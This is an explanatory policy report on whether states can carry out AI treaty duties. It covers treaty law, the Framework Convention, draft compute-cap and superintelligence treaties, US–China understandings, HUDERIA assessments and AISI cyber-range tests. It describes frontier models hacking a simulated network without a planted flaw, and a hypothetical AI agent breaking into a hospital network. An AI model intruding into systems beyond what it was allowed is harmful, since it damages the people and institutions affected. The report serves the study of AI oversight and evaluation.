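# Can States Carry Out AI Treaty Duties? Risk Assessment, Moratoria and Supervision

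## What makes a treaty duty implementable

A treaty duty is implementable if a willing state can carry it out with the law, staff, money and technology it has or can get in the time allowed. Existing and proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) contain duties that vary widely in difficulty. Some concern the assessment of risks from AI systems, and others require governments to supervise the companies and public agencies that build or use AI. Some would impose a moratorium, meaning a ban that lasts until a set date or until stated conditions hold. Almost any government can publish a report on its AI policy, since this takes only a few officials and a website. Very few governments could today test whether one of the most capable AI models would help a user make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. That work requires access to the model,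 scarce specialists, expensive computing equipment and a test that measures the right thing.

Few states appear to be close to testing such models. AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists ten members of the international network of public bodies that work on the problem: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership is only a rough guide, since a member may depend on others for the actual testing, and China, home to several leading developers, is outside the network.

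### Models, chips and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so a model can lose the label within a year or two. Developers train a model by feeding a program very large amounts of text and other data and adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs are good. Running the model, also called inference, means using the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a frontier model is a long, concentrated effort, but the model can then run in many locations at once for as long as it has users. A ban on training alone therefore leaves existing models in use.

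Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Some laws and proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies. Developers train models on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of operations in parallel, and install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the necessary power and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

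An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. It differs from verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

### From signature to enforcement

Suppose a treaty required each party to ensure that no developer on its territory releases a frontier model without an independent evaluation for dangerous capabilities. Several things have to happen before this duty affects a developer.

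The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the official British edition of the 1969 agreement that governs treaties between states, sets out the general rules for signing and ratifying a treaty. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet commit a state to its duties. Article 18 only obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the later formal act by which the state accepts the treaty as binding, and the state becomes a party once the treaty is also in force, which usually requires a minimum number of ratifications.

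Treaty duties can stall for years at the ratification stage. The Vienna Convention's text dates from May 1969, but it needed 35 ratifications or accessions and did not enter into force until January 1980, which would be a long delay for a treaty on AI. Brazil signed on the first day, yet the British edition of July 1980 still shows no ratification date for Brazil.

A government that doubts its ability to carry out a duty can enter a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. It cannot do this if the treaty forbids the reservation or if the reservation conflicts with the treaty's purpose. Article 19 allows reservations only when a state signs or joins the treaty, so a state that discovers the problem afterwards can no longer enter one.

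In many countries, a treaty does not bind private companies until the legislature acts. Some treaties make this step easy. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in its explanatory report on the Framework Convention, its AI treaty, that parties may "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing legislation, administrative measures, guidance or case law can be enough. This flexibility suits countries with different legal systems. For the testing duty, though, similar wording might let a government claim compliance by citing a product-safety law that gives no official the right to examine an unreleased model.

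After that the work is administrative, and a country with an excellent statute can still lack the staff and information to do it. A new supervisory authority or an existing ministry must have the job and enough people to carry it out. It needs to know which models are in training, how capable they are and when they are due for release, information that mostly sits with the developer. It also needs the power to delay a release or impose a fine, and must be willing to use that power on a company that may be much larger than the agency. Finally, the state reports to the other parties, who need some way to check the report.

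Under international law, whether a state has breached a duty depends on what the duty requires, not on where in this chain the failure lies. The governing rules are the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and other bodies use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) records 154 instances up to January 2010. Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires. Passing a law is sometimes enough, but it would not be in the testing example, where the duty is to ensure that evaluations precede releases.

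### Conduct and result

The International Court of Justice explained the difference between obligations of conduct and obligations of result in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal to achieve the objective, but not if it uses them and still falls short. It breaches an obligation of result if the required result does not come about.

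The Court declined to say that obligations of result are harder to meet than obligations of conduct. Under the UN climate convention, publishing a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions is an obligation of result, while cooperating on technologies that reduce emissions is an obligation of conduct. A duty to publish an AI policy report would resemble the inventory duty, because a state either publishes or does not, and nearly every state can. But where the duty is to adopt policies and measures against climate change, the Court held that adopting them as a mere formality is not enough. They must be able to achieve the required goal.

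Drafters could write the testing duty as a duty of conduct ("Take all reasonable steps to evaluate frontier models before release") or a duty of result ("Ensure that no release happens without an evaluation"). The second version is a duty to prevent an event. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches such a duty when the event occurs, and the breach continues for as long as the event does. One unevaluated release by a careless developer could therefore put the state in breach, even if its agency had worked hard.

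Courts do not always separate the two types. The United Nations volume describes *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), in which Italian courts tried a man in his absence and without actual notice. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, yet it still examined what more Italy could have done. In a 1988 case about demonstrations in Austria, the same court held that a state must take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed peacefully but cannot guarantee that they will.

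The distinction matters for poorer states because the standard of "all the means at its disposal" depends on what means a state has. The climate treaties go further and expressly provide for differing national capabilities. In the United Nations text of its opinion, the Court describes this principle as a guide to interpretation, including in environmental treaties that do not state it, and adds that it creates no new obligations. It is an open question whether a court would read a similar principle into an AI treaty that did not state one. A state that expects to need such allowances should probably not rely on a court to do so.

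### Four reasons for failure

Imagine that, three years after ratifying the testing treaty, a party has evaluated nothing. From outside, very different explanations can look the same.

The government may be unwilling, in that it has the means or could get them but prefers to protect a domestic developer or spend the money elsewhere. Such a government has a motive to claim that it is unable to comply. Burundi expelled the Libyan managers of a joint company and then argued, in an arbitration that ended in 1991, that it was impossible for the Libyan shareholder to continue to take part in the management. According to the United Nations volume, the tribunal replied that Burundi's own unilateral decision had caused the impossibility.

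A government may be unable to carry out a duty that other governments can. It may have no evaluators and be unable to match what companies pay them, or the developer may keep the model in another country and ignore the government's letters. This kind of inability depends on how much time and help the state has. A state that could not run an evaluation within one year might be able to within five, or might use another country's laboratory.

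A treaty may also demand something that nobody yet knows how to do, in which case a bigger budget for one agency solves little. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to display it. Showing that the ability is absent is much harder, since a different prompt or better tools might bring it out. Evaluation methods are still so unsettled that, according to AISI, the international testing network has refocused on strengthening the science behind them. Some states can therefore carry out a duty to run an evaluation now, but perhaps none can carry out a duty to establish that a model is safe.

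The last possibility is that the text is too vague for anyone to tell whether the state has failed. Vagueness is often deliberate. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas explain that states joining a framework convention first accept underspecified obligations and later fill them in through protocols. They warn that many such conventions have proved ineffective. Loose wording does let states with little capacity join early and do what they can. But if the testing treaty merely required "appropriate evaluation", a party that sent each developer a questionnaire could say it had complied, and the other parties would have trouble proving otherwise.

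These explanations often overlap, and a government that lacks staff may also not want to comply. It makes sense to start with the text, then ask whether any state has managed the task, and only then ask about this state's resources and motives. This order avoids wasting time on accusations of bad faith over something no one can do.

### What the law says about incapacity

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention makes every treaty in force binding on its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from citing its internal law to justify a failure to perform. A government therefore cannot defend itself by saying that parliament rejected the implementing bill. The legislature is an organ of the state, so in international law its refusal is the state's own conduct.

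Two articles allow a state to end or suspend its participation when circumstances change. Article 61 lets a state end its participation because of impossibility only if the treaty depends on a particular object and that object has disappeared for good or no longer exists. The usual examples are an island that sinks or a river that dries up, and the drafters had only hypothetical cases to offer. If the impossibility is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. Delegates at the conference that negotiated the Convention considered a proposal to include cases in which serious financial difficulties made certain payments impossible, but they declined to make this a ground for ending or suspending a treaty.

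Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the duties still to be performed. States would struggle to argue that rapid technical progress was unforeseen, even if it made evaluating a model a hundred times more expensive, because they know when they negotiate an AI treaty that the technology moves fast. Neither article helps a state whose own breach caused the problem.

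Article 65 also requires the state to notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, allow them at least three months to object. Under Article 44, it can drop a single duty that it finds too hard only if the clause is separable from the rest of the treaty, the clause was not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing to perform the rest would not be unjust.

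Force majeure, under Article 23 of the Commission's articles, leaves the treaty in force and removes the wrongfulness of a particular failure for as long as the situation lasts. The state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made performance materially impossible. An earthquake that destroyed a country's only evaluation laboratory might meet this test while the laboratory was being rebuilt. A shortage of evaluators almost certainly would not, because the commentary in the United Nations volume excludes circumstances that merely make performance more difficult, "for example due to some political or economic crisis".

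Tribunals have applied the test strictly. In the *Russian Indemnity* case of 1912, over money that the Ottoman government owed to Russia, the arbitrators accepted the principle of force majeure but rejected the plea because payment was not materially impossible. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's court, took much the same approach in 1929 to disputes over Serbian and Brazilian loans. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 concerned two French officers whom France had agreed to keep on a Pacific island after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand. France removed them early and pleaded force majeure, among other things. The tribunal held that the test is "absolute and material impossibility", and that it is not enough for a duty to become more burdensome.

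Lack of money or staff rarely excuses a breach. A shortage usually makes a duty slow or expensive to perform rather than impossible. It is seldom unforeseen, since a government can count its experts before it ratifies. It also often results from the government's own choices about budgets and salaries, and a state cannot rely on Article 23 if its own conduct brought the situation about. According to the commentary, however, the state's contribution must be substantial, and an honest misjudgement that looks wrong only in hindsight does not rule out the excuse. A state also loses the excuse if it accepted the risk in advance, but the acceptance must be unequivocal, and ratification alone probably does not qualify.

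Treaty law fits worst where nobody can yet do what a treaty requires. Article 61 does not obviously apply, because a reliable test that never existed has not disappeared, and a state has no sudden event on which to base a claim of force majeure. Article 48 lets a state challenge its consent if it was mistaken about a fact it assumed to exist when it made the treaty, but not if the circumstances should have alerted it to the error. Public disagreement among AI evaluators would be such a warning. The better argument may be about how to interpret the treaty. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets a court consult the negotiating record where the ordinary reading leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If that record showed that the negotiators knew of no reliable test, a court might read "ensure" as a duty to use the best methods available.

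## What existing and proposed AI agreements ask of states

Governments have signed one broad treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and it is not yet in force. Researchers have drafted much stricter treaties, but no government has adopted any of them. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, announced several understandings with each other in late 2026 but published very little about what these require.

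### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the European Union. Its ministers adopted the Convention in May 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, took part in the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, but China did not.

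The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI covers activities in the lifecycle of AI systems, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its parties must ensure that the rights they already protect also hold when software helps decide who gets a welfare payment, a loan or a job. It creates no new human rights and does not regulate the technology as such. Article 3 mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 16, on risk assessment, requires testing before a system's first use only "where appropriate", so a state that never tested a frontier model could argue that it had complied.

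Article 3 requires each party to apply the whole Convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's official list, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name any. The EU will implement the AI Act, its 2024 AI regulation, to apply the principles and obligations to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ratification may therefore have added little to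 what EU law already required.

Ukraine also declared that the Convention will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control there. Article 32 lets a state specify the territory to which the Convention applies, so Ukraine did not have to take on duties it cannot carry out there.

The Convention has wide exemptions for security and defence. A party need not apply it to activities related to protecting its national security interests, although those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It creates no court or inspectorate to review a government's claim that, for example, a surveillance system serves national security.

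Even within its scope, the Convention gives governments much freedom. Because they may "adopt or maintain" measures, even general laws on data protection or discrimination that do not mention AI can count as compliance. Under Article 1, measures should also be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, each party is expected to begin by assessing the risks in a given context, and decides for itself how to balance the competing interests.

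Article 30 requires five signatories to ratify the Convention, including at least three Council of Europe member states, before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Council of Europe's ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

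These conditions were not close to being met. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least four more ratifications were needed, including three from member states. Fifteen member states had signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but no EU country had signed in its own name. Even if four signatories had ratified the next day, the Convention could not have entered into force before February 2027. Nobody had ratified it in 2025, so the web pages that say it entered into force that year are wrong.

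### Drafts of stricter treaties

The stricter drafts come from people who fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, even human extinction. These drafts mostly deal with the training of very capable models, which the Framework Convention barely addresses.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written at the AI company Conjecture, contains a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" with two compute thresholds. Parties must prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above the higher threshold. Because the ban includes possession and use, it would cover models that already exist. Between the two thresholds, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. Parties must also prohibit human-level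 AI and superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in most or all domains), regardless of how much compute they use.

One article of this compute cap treaty deals directly with state capacity. It requires each party to develop an emergency plan and test it regularly, to show that it can detect and halt a dangerous training run or stop a dangerous model from spreading. Passing a law would not be enough to satisfy this article, because a failed drill would show that the government could not carry out its plan.

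The ban's weak point is enforcement. Parties would have to report their own large concentrations of chips, negotiate in good faith to create an international verification agency, and negotiate a protocol for independent investigators. The ban would therefore bind them before anyone had the power to check compliance, and that might not change if the negotiations failed. Until the negotiations succeeded, the parties would have an annual review conference in Geneva and whatever they could find out about each other.

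*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and outlines a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Companies could otherwise continue, which makes the plan easier to accept than a ban, but it relies more on evaluators being able to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The existing network, which China has not joined, cannot pause development.

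The most demanding texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, and from a book by two of its leading figures. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, track AI chips, verify what the chips do and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

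The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has much the same structure as MIRI's agreement. The draft's introduction says that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and that many of the numbers are guesses. It also says that several treaties would probably share the work in practice.

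This draft superintelligence treaty defines its target as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can be sure how much further progress would produce such a system, so the draft also bans steps towards it, including large training runs and some kinds of research. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that the aim is superintelligence, so accusers would not have to prove intent, which is usually very hard from outside.

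Parties would have to move all but small groups of AI chips into declared facilities and accept continuous monitoring there. They would also have to let inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. At home, each would need an agency able to penalise banned research. A new International Superintelligence Agency would run the system, with three main organs:

- A conference of all the parties would set policy and the budget.
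- An Executive Council of 15 members would approve inspections and decide whether a party had violated the treaty. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other ten would be elected.
- A Technical Secretariat would do the monitoring. Its head could change the compute thresholds at once in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

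Each member of the Executive Council has one vote and most decisions need only a majority, so neither the United States nor China could veto a finding against itself, as each can veto a Security Council resolution. After such a finding, the Council could require a party to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows parties to sabotage or attack AI facilities, even in countries that never joined. These provisions follow from the belief that one violation anywhere could kill everyone, and a government that does not share this belief has little reason to accept them.

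### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a communication channel for incidents (fact sheet quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the term covers much more than the superintelligence that the draft treaties would ban.

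China's Foreign Ministry also announced a mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. Its one-page statement had few details, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

The fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other. Before the summit, US officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats, which would have provided at least a rough test for which incidents to report. Based on what the two sides have published, if an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake, Washington would have a channel to warn Beijing but no clear duty to use it.

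The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. No official could implement such an undertaking, because it does not specify anything a government must do or avoid doing.

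The understanding on military AI is somewhat more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it the next day, in remarks reported by Reuters and carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These commitments differ, because a defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile makes a military decision, but few people would call each shot a major action. Bessent's account also comes from the American side only, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

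The vagueness partly reflects US policy. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, as Stan reports.

Trump made a similar point to the APEC leaders, though accounts of his wording differ. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency IANS based on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish account, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The first wording would include strict national laws, while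 the second is aimed at international ones. Both accounts also report Trump saying that AI has some bad elements, which need careful management.

On either version, the United States is unlikely to accept an international agency with authority over its data centres while this policy lasts. It signed the Framework Convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Kratsios's objection leaves more room for bilateral promises that each government carries out and judges for itself, such as the 2026 understandings.

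### The duties compared

The table marks each duty as one of conduct, one of result or absent, and names who would judge performance. The marks follow the wording of the texts, which no court has interpreted, and some are open to argument. The marks for the US–China understandings rest on public statements, which probably do not create binding obligations. The table has no separate column for the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues, which outlines a treaty without drafting its articles, or for MIRI's agreement, which largely matches the superintelligence treaty from the book's website.

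| Duty | Framework Convention | Compute cap treaty | Superintelligence treaty | US–China understandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Conduct: take measures to identify and reduce risks. Judge: each party | Result: make developers show safeguards. Judge: each party | Result: submit mid-sized training runs for review. Judge: the agency | Conduct: exchange views on risks. Judge: each side |
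| Ban or pause | Conduct: consider whether some uses need a ban. Judge: each party | Result: prohibit systems above the cap. Judge: none until an agency exists | Result: prevent training above the cap. Judge: the agency's Council | Result, on the US account: keep humans involved in major military actions. Judge: each side |
| Count chips | Absent | Result: declare large concentrations. Judge: none until an agency exists | Result: register chip clusters and move them to declared sites. Judge: the agency | Absent |
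| Verify use | Absent | Conduct: negotiate about inspections. Judge: each party | Result: accept continuous checks. Judge: the agency | Absent |
| Supervise | Result: have an oversight body or mechanism. Judge: each party | Result: regulate and monitor developers. Judge: each party | Result: have an agency that penalises banned research. Judge: the international agency | Absent |
| Report | Result: report periodically on implementation. Judge: the parties' conference, without power to penalise | Result: report suspected dangerous development. Judge: each party at first | Result: give notice of training runs and chip transfers. Judge: the agency | Result: set up an incident channel, with no stated duty to use it. Judge: each side |
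| Respond to breaches | Conduct: seek a peaceful settlement. Judge: the states in dispute | Conduct: seek a peaceful settlement. Judge: the states in dispute | Result: admit inspectors and carry out the Council's orders. Judge: the Council | Absent |

Duties marked "result" vary in how hard they are to meet. The Framework Convention's duties to have an oversight mechanism and submit reports are within a government's own control. The superintelligence treaty obliges parties to "prohibit and prevent" dangerous development, so success depends on companies and individuals who may be trying to hide what they do. The compute cap treaty mostly uses "prohibit" alone, so a state with a strict law and serious enforcement would have a better argument that it had complied even if a company broke that law.

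The Framework Convention leaves most decisions to the governments that must carry it out. Each government decides which risks matter, whether its existing law is enough and which activities concern national security. The parties' conference can discuss these decisions and make recommendations. The superintelligence treaty moves nearly all such decisions to an international body, and the compute cap treaty would do something similar if its agency were ever created. So far, governments have been willing to sign only texts that leave the decisions with them. This may change after a serious accident, but states might still lack the staff and technology that the stricter texts require.

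None of these agreements, signed or announced, obliges governments to count AI chips or check what the chips are doing. This gap is tolerable for the Framework Convention, because a court or an ombudsman can examine an unfair welfare algorithm without knowing how many chips the country has. It would be far more damaging to a moratorium on training, because each party would want to know whether the others were secretly continuing to train.

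If the agency cannot get sufficient assurance about how a party is using its AI hardware, the superintelligence treaty requires the party to power the hardware off and inspectors to confirm that it stays off. Factories must also stop making AI chips if the agency cannot track their output. Switching off a data centre takes far less expertise than proving what its chips have computed, so a state could comply even if the monitoring technology never matured. A country with a few chip clusters might tolerate a shutdown, but the United States and China would risk losing services that their companies, hospitals and government offices rely on, and either might well refuse.

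## Assessing the risks of AI systems

Treaty texts use "risk assessment" for two very different tasks. The first is to work out how a particular AI system, used by a particular office or company, might affect people's rights. Most governments already employ the kinds of people who can do this. The second is to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, which very few governments can do today.

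Being good at testing AI models' capabilities does not help much with preventing harms that require little capability. The British MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that AISI's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. AISI mostly tests how capable models are, and a model does not have to be especially capable to produce such images.

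### Article 16 and the HUDERIA method

Article 16(1) of the Framework Convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems by considering their actual and potential effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government can require the agencies and companies that build or use the systems to assess them, so it does not have to assess every system itself.

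Under paragraph 2, the measures must take account of the system's context and intended use, and of how severe and probable the harm is. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people affected and require tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. Assessors must repeat the assessment over the system's life, monitor for harm and keep written records. Under paragraph 3, each party must have measures that "seek to ensure" that harmful effects are adequately addressed, and the records of those effects should inform later assessments.

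The duties to assess risk are mostly duties of conduct, so nobody has to prove that a system is harmless. But a purely formal assessment that could never detect a harm would probably not satisfy them.

The Council of Europe has published a method called HUDERIA for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) states that the method has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the Convention, and that parties may use only parts of it or choose another method.

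Suppose a city wants software that scores 100,000 welfare claimants for signs of fraud. HUDERIA's first element is a context-based risk analysis, in which the assessment team writes down what the software is for, what data it uses, how far officials will be involved and whom it could affect. The team then looks for risk factors. Errors in welfare decisions harm people who have little money to fall back on. If past investigations concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, software trained on their records will probably concentrate on the same places. Staff may also lack the training or confidence to overrule a score.

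Next the team estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how reversible it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that the software flags 80% of them along with 5% of honest claimants. It would flag 1,600 fraudsters and 4,900 honest people, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The harm is small if a flag only prompts a caseworker to read the file. But if a flag stops payments automatically, thousands of honest people could miss their rent, and repaying them later would not reverse an eviction.

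The team then assigns the system a risk level and considers what HUDERIA calls "zero questions", which ask whether to build the system at all. Would an existing method, such as comparing claims with tax records, work better? Does the city have the people and resources to control the risks? If checking a flag takes two hours, 6,500 flags would take 13,000 hours, a year of full-time work for about eight caseworkers. A city that cannot spare them has a good reason to drop the project or limit the number of flags.

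If the project goes ahead, the second element is consultation with the people affected. Claimants might explain that people with irregular working hours often report their income late, which the software would wrongly flag as fraud. The third element is a fuller assessment that uses this information to correct the first estimates. The fourth is a mitigation plan, under which the city might keep paying claimants until a caseworker has confirmed fraud, compare error rates between groups and offer a quick appeal. The team reviews the assessment when the software, the law or the population of claimants changes.

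HUDERIA has no set formula for combining severity and probability, so two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same software. This makes it hard for other parties to judge whether an assessment was done well. Numerical tests are easier to check. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Pre 2* (2025), the government adviser Murielle Popa-Fabre described Chinese rules under which an AI system must give acceptable answers to 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse no more than 5%. However, such figures would not show whether a fraud detector treats migrants unfairly.

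Assessing the risks takes few resources. HUDERIA recommends a mixed team with knowledge of subjects such as human rights, data protection, data science and software testing. Four or five people could probably assess one fraud detector in a few months, without security clearances or a large computer. The city already holds the claimants' data, but it needs a contract that lets it examine the supplier's software and error rates.

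The bigger difficulty is the number of assessments, since a country may have hundreds of such systems spread across ministries and small towns. Jordi Ascensi Sala, who headed Andorra's delegation to the committee that negotiated the Convention, told the same panel that municipalities and small companies would need training tools and shared libraries of knowledge. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* describes a three-day HUDERIA Academy in June 2025 with about 90 participants, a small start for a treaty open to countries around the world. The guidance was also incomplete in April 2026, with detailed materials available for the risk analysis but not yet for consulting people and dividing up responsibilities.

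There is little evidence from practice. Slides by the Council of Europe (2024) mention a piloting programme, but its results and costs do not appear to be public. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* (2024), a company blog post with a later update, names Norway and Spain among the governments that have begun pilots. This is weak evidence, because the post's dates for HUDERIA's adoption conflict with the Council of Europe's own. Even without pilot data, it seems likely that most states could carry out Article 16 within a year or two of starting, though there is a greater risk that they will do it badly without anyone noticing.

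### Testing a frontier model

Testing for dangerous capabilities makes far heavier demands. The table gives a rough estimate of what a government needs at each step.

| Step | Staff | Computing power | Secrecy clearance | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the model | Lawyers, security engineers | Little if the developer hosts the model, a chip cluster if the state must | Sometimes, to protect unreleased models | The developer's consent or a power to compel it |
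| Design the test | Specialists in hacking or biology, contractors | Modest | Usually for weapons-related tests | Permission to use classified data |
| Draw out full ability | Machine-learning engineers | Large | As for the design | A version with safeguards off |
| Run the test | Engineers, security staff | Moderate for cyber tests | As for the design | Authority to run attack tools, clear liability |
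| Interpret the result | Specialists, statisticians | Modest | For sensitive findings | The model's full record of actions |
| Decide | Senior officials, lawyers | None | For sensitive findings | Power to delay or restrict a release |

A test that AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows what these steps involve. It used Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as the institute's hardest yet.

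AISI first needed versions of the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI supplied such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Few governments get such access. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a government that annoys a developer could lose access unless it has a legal power to demand it.

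Designing the test took much longer than running it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk at an AI safety event, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute first adapted public hacking puzzles. These were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, so it began to build its own networks. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not, so the models had to find a route that the designers had not planted.

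Tests of whether an AI system could help someone build weapons need more secrecy than other tests. The Institute for Progress expects American officials to develop the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with the homeland security or energy departments, which have the relevant expertise. A state with no biodefence laboratory may not know enough to judge whether an AI system's answer is dangerous or just wrong.

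Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability by giving it good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. A model's score can change a great deal with the number of tokens (small chunks of text) it is allowed to read and write. On an older and easier range, The Last Ones, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, and the model succeeded in three. At that rate, a government that could run only one attempt would have had about a 70% chance of seeing the model fail.

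On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, though AISI thinks that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it. Both Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

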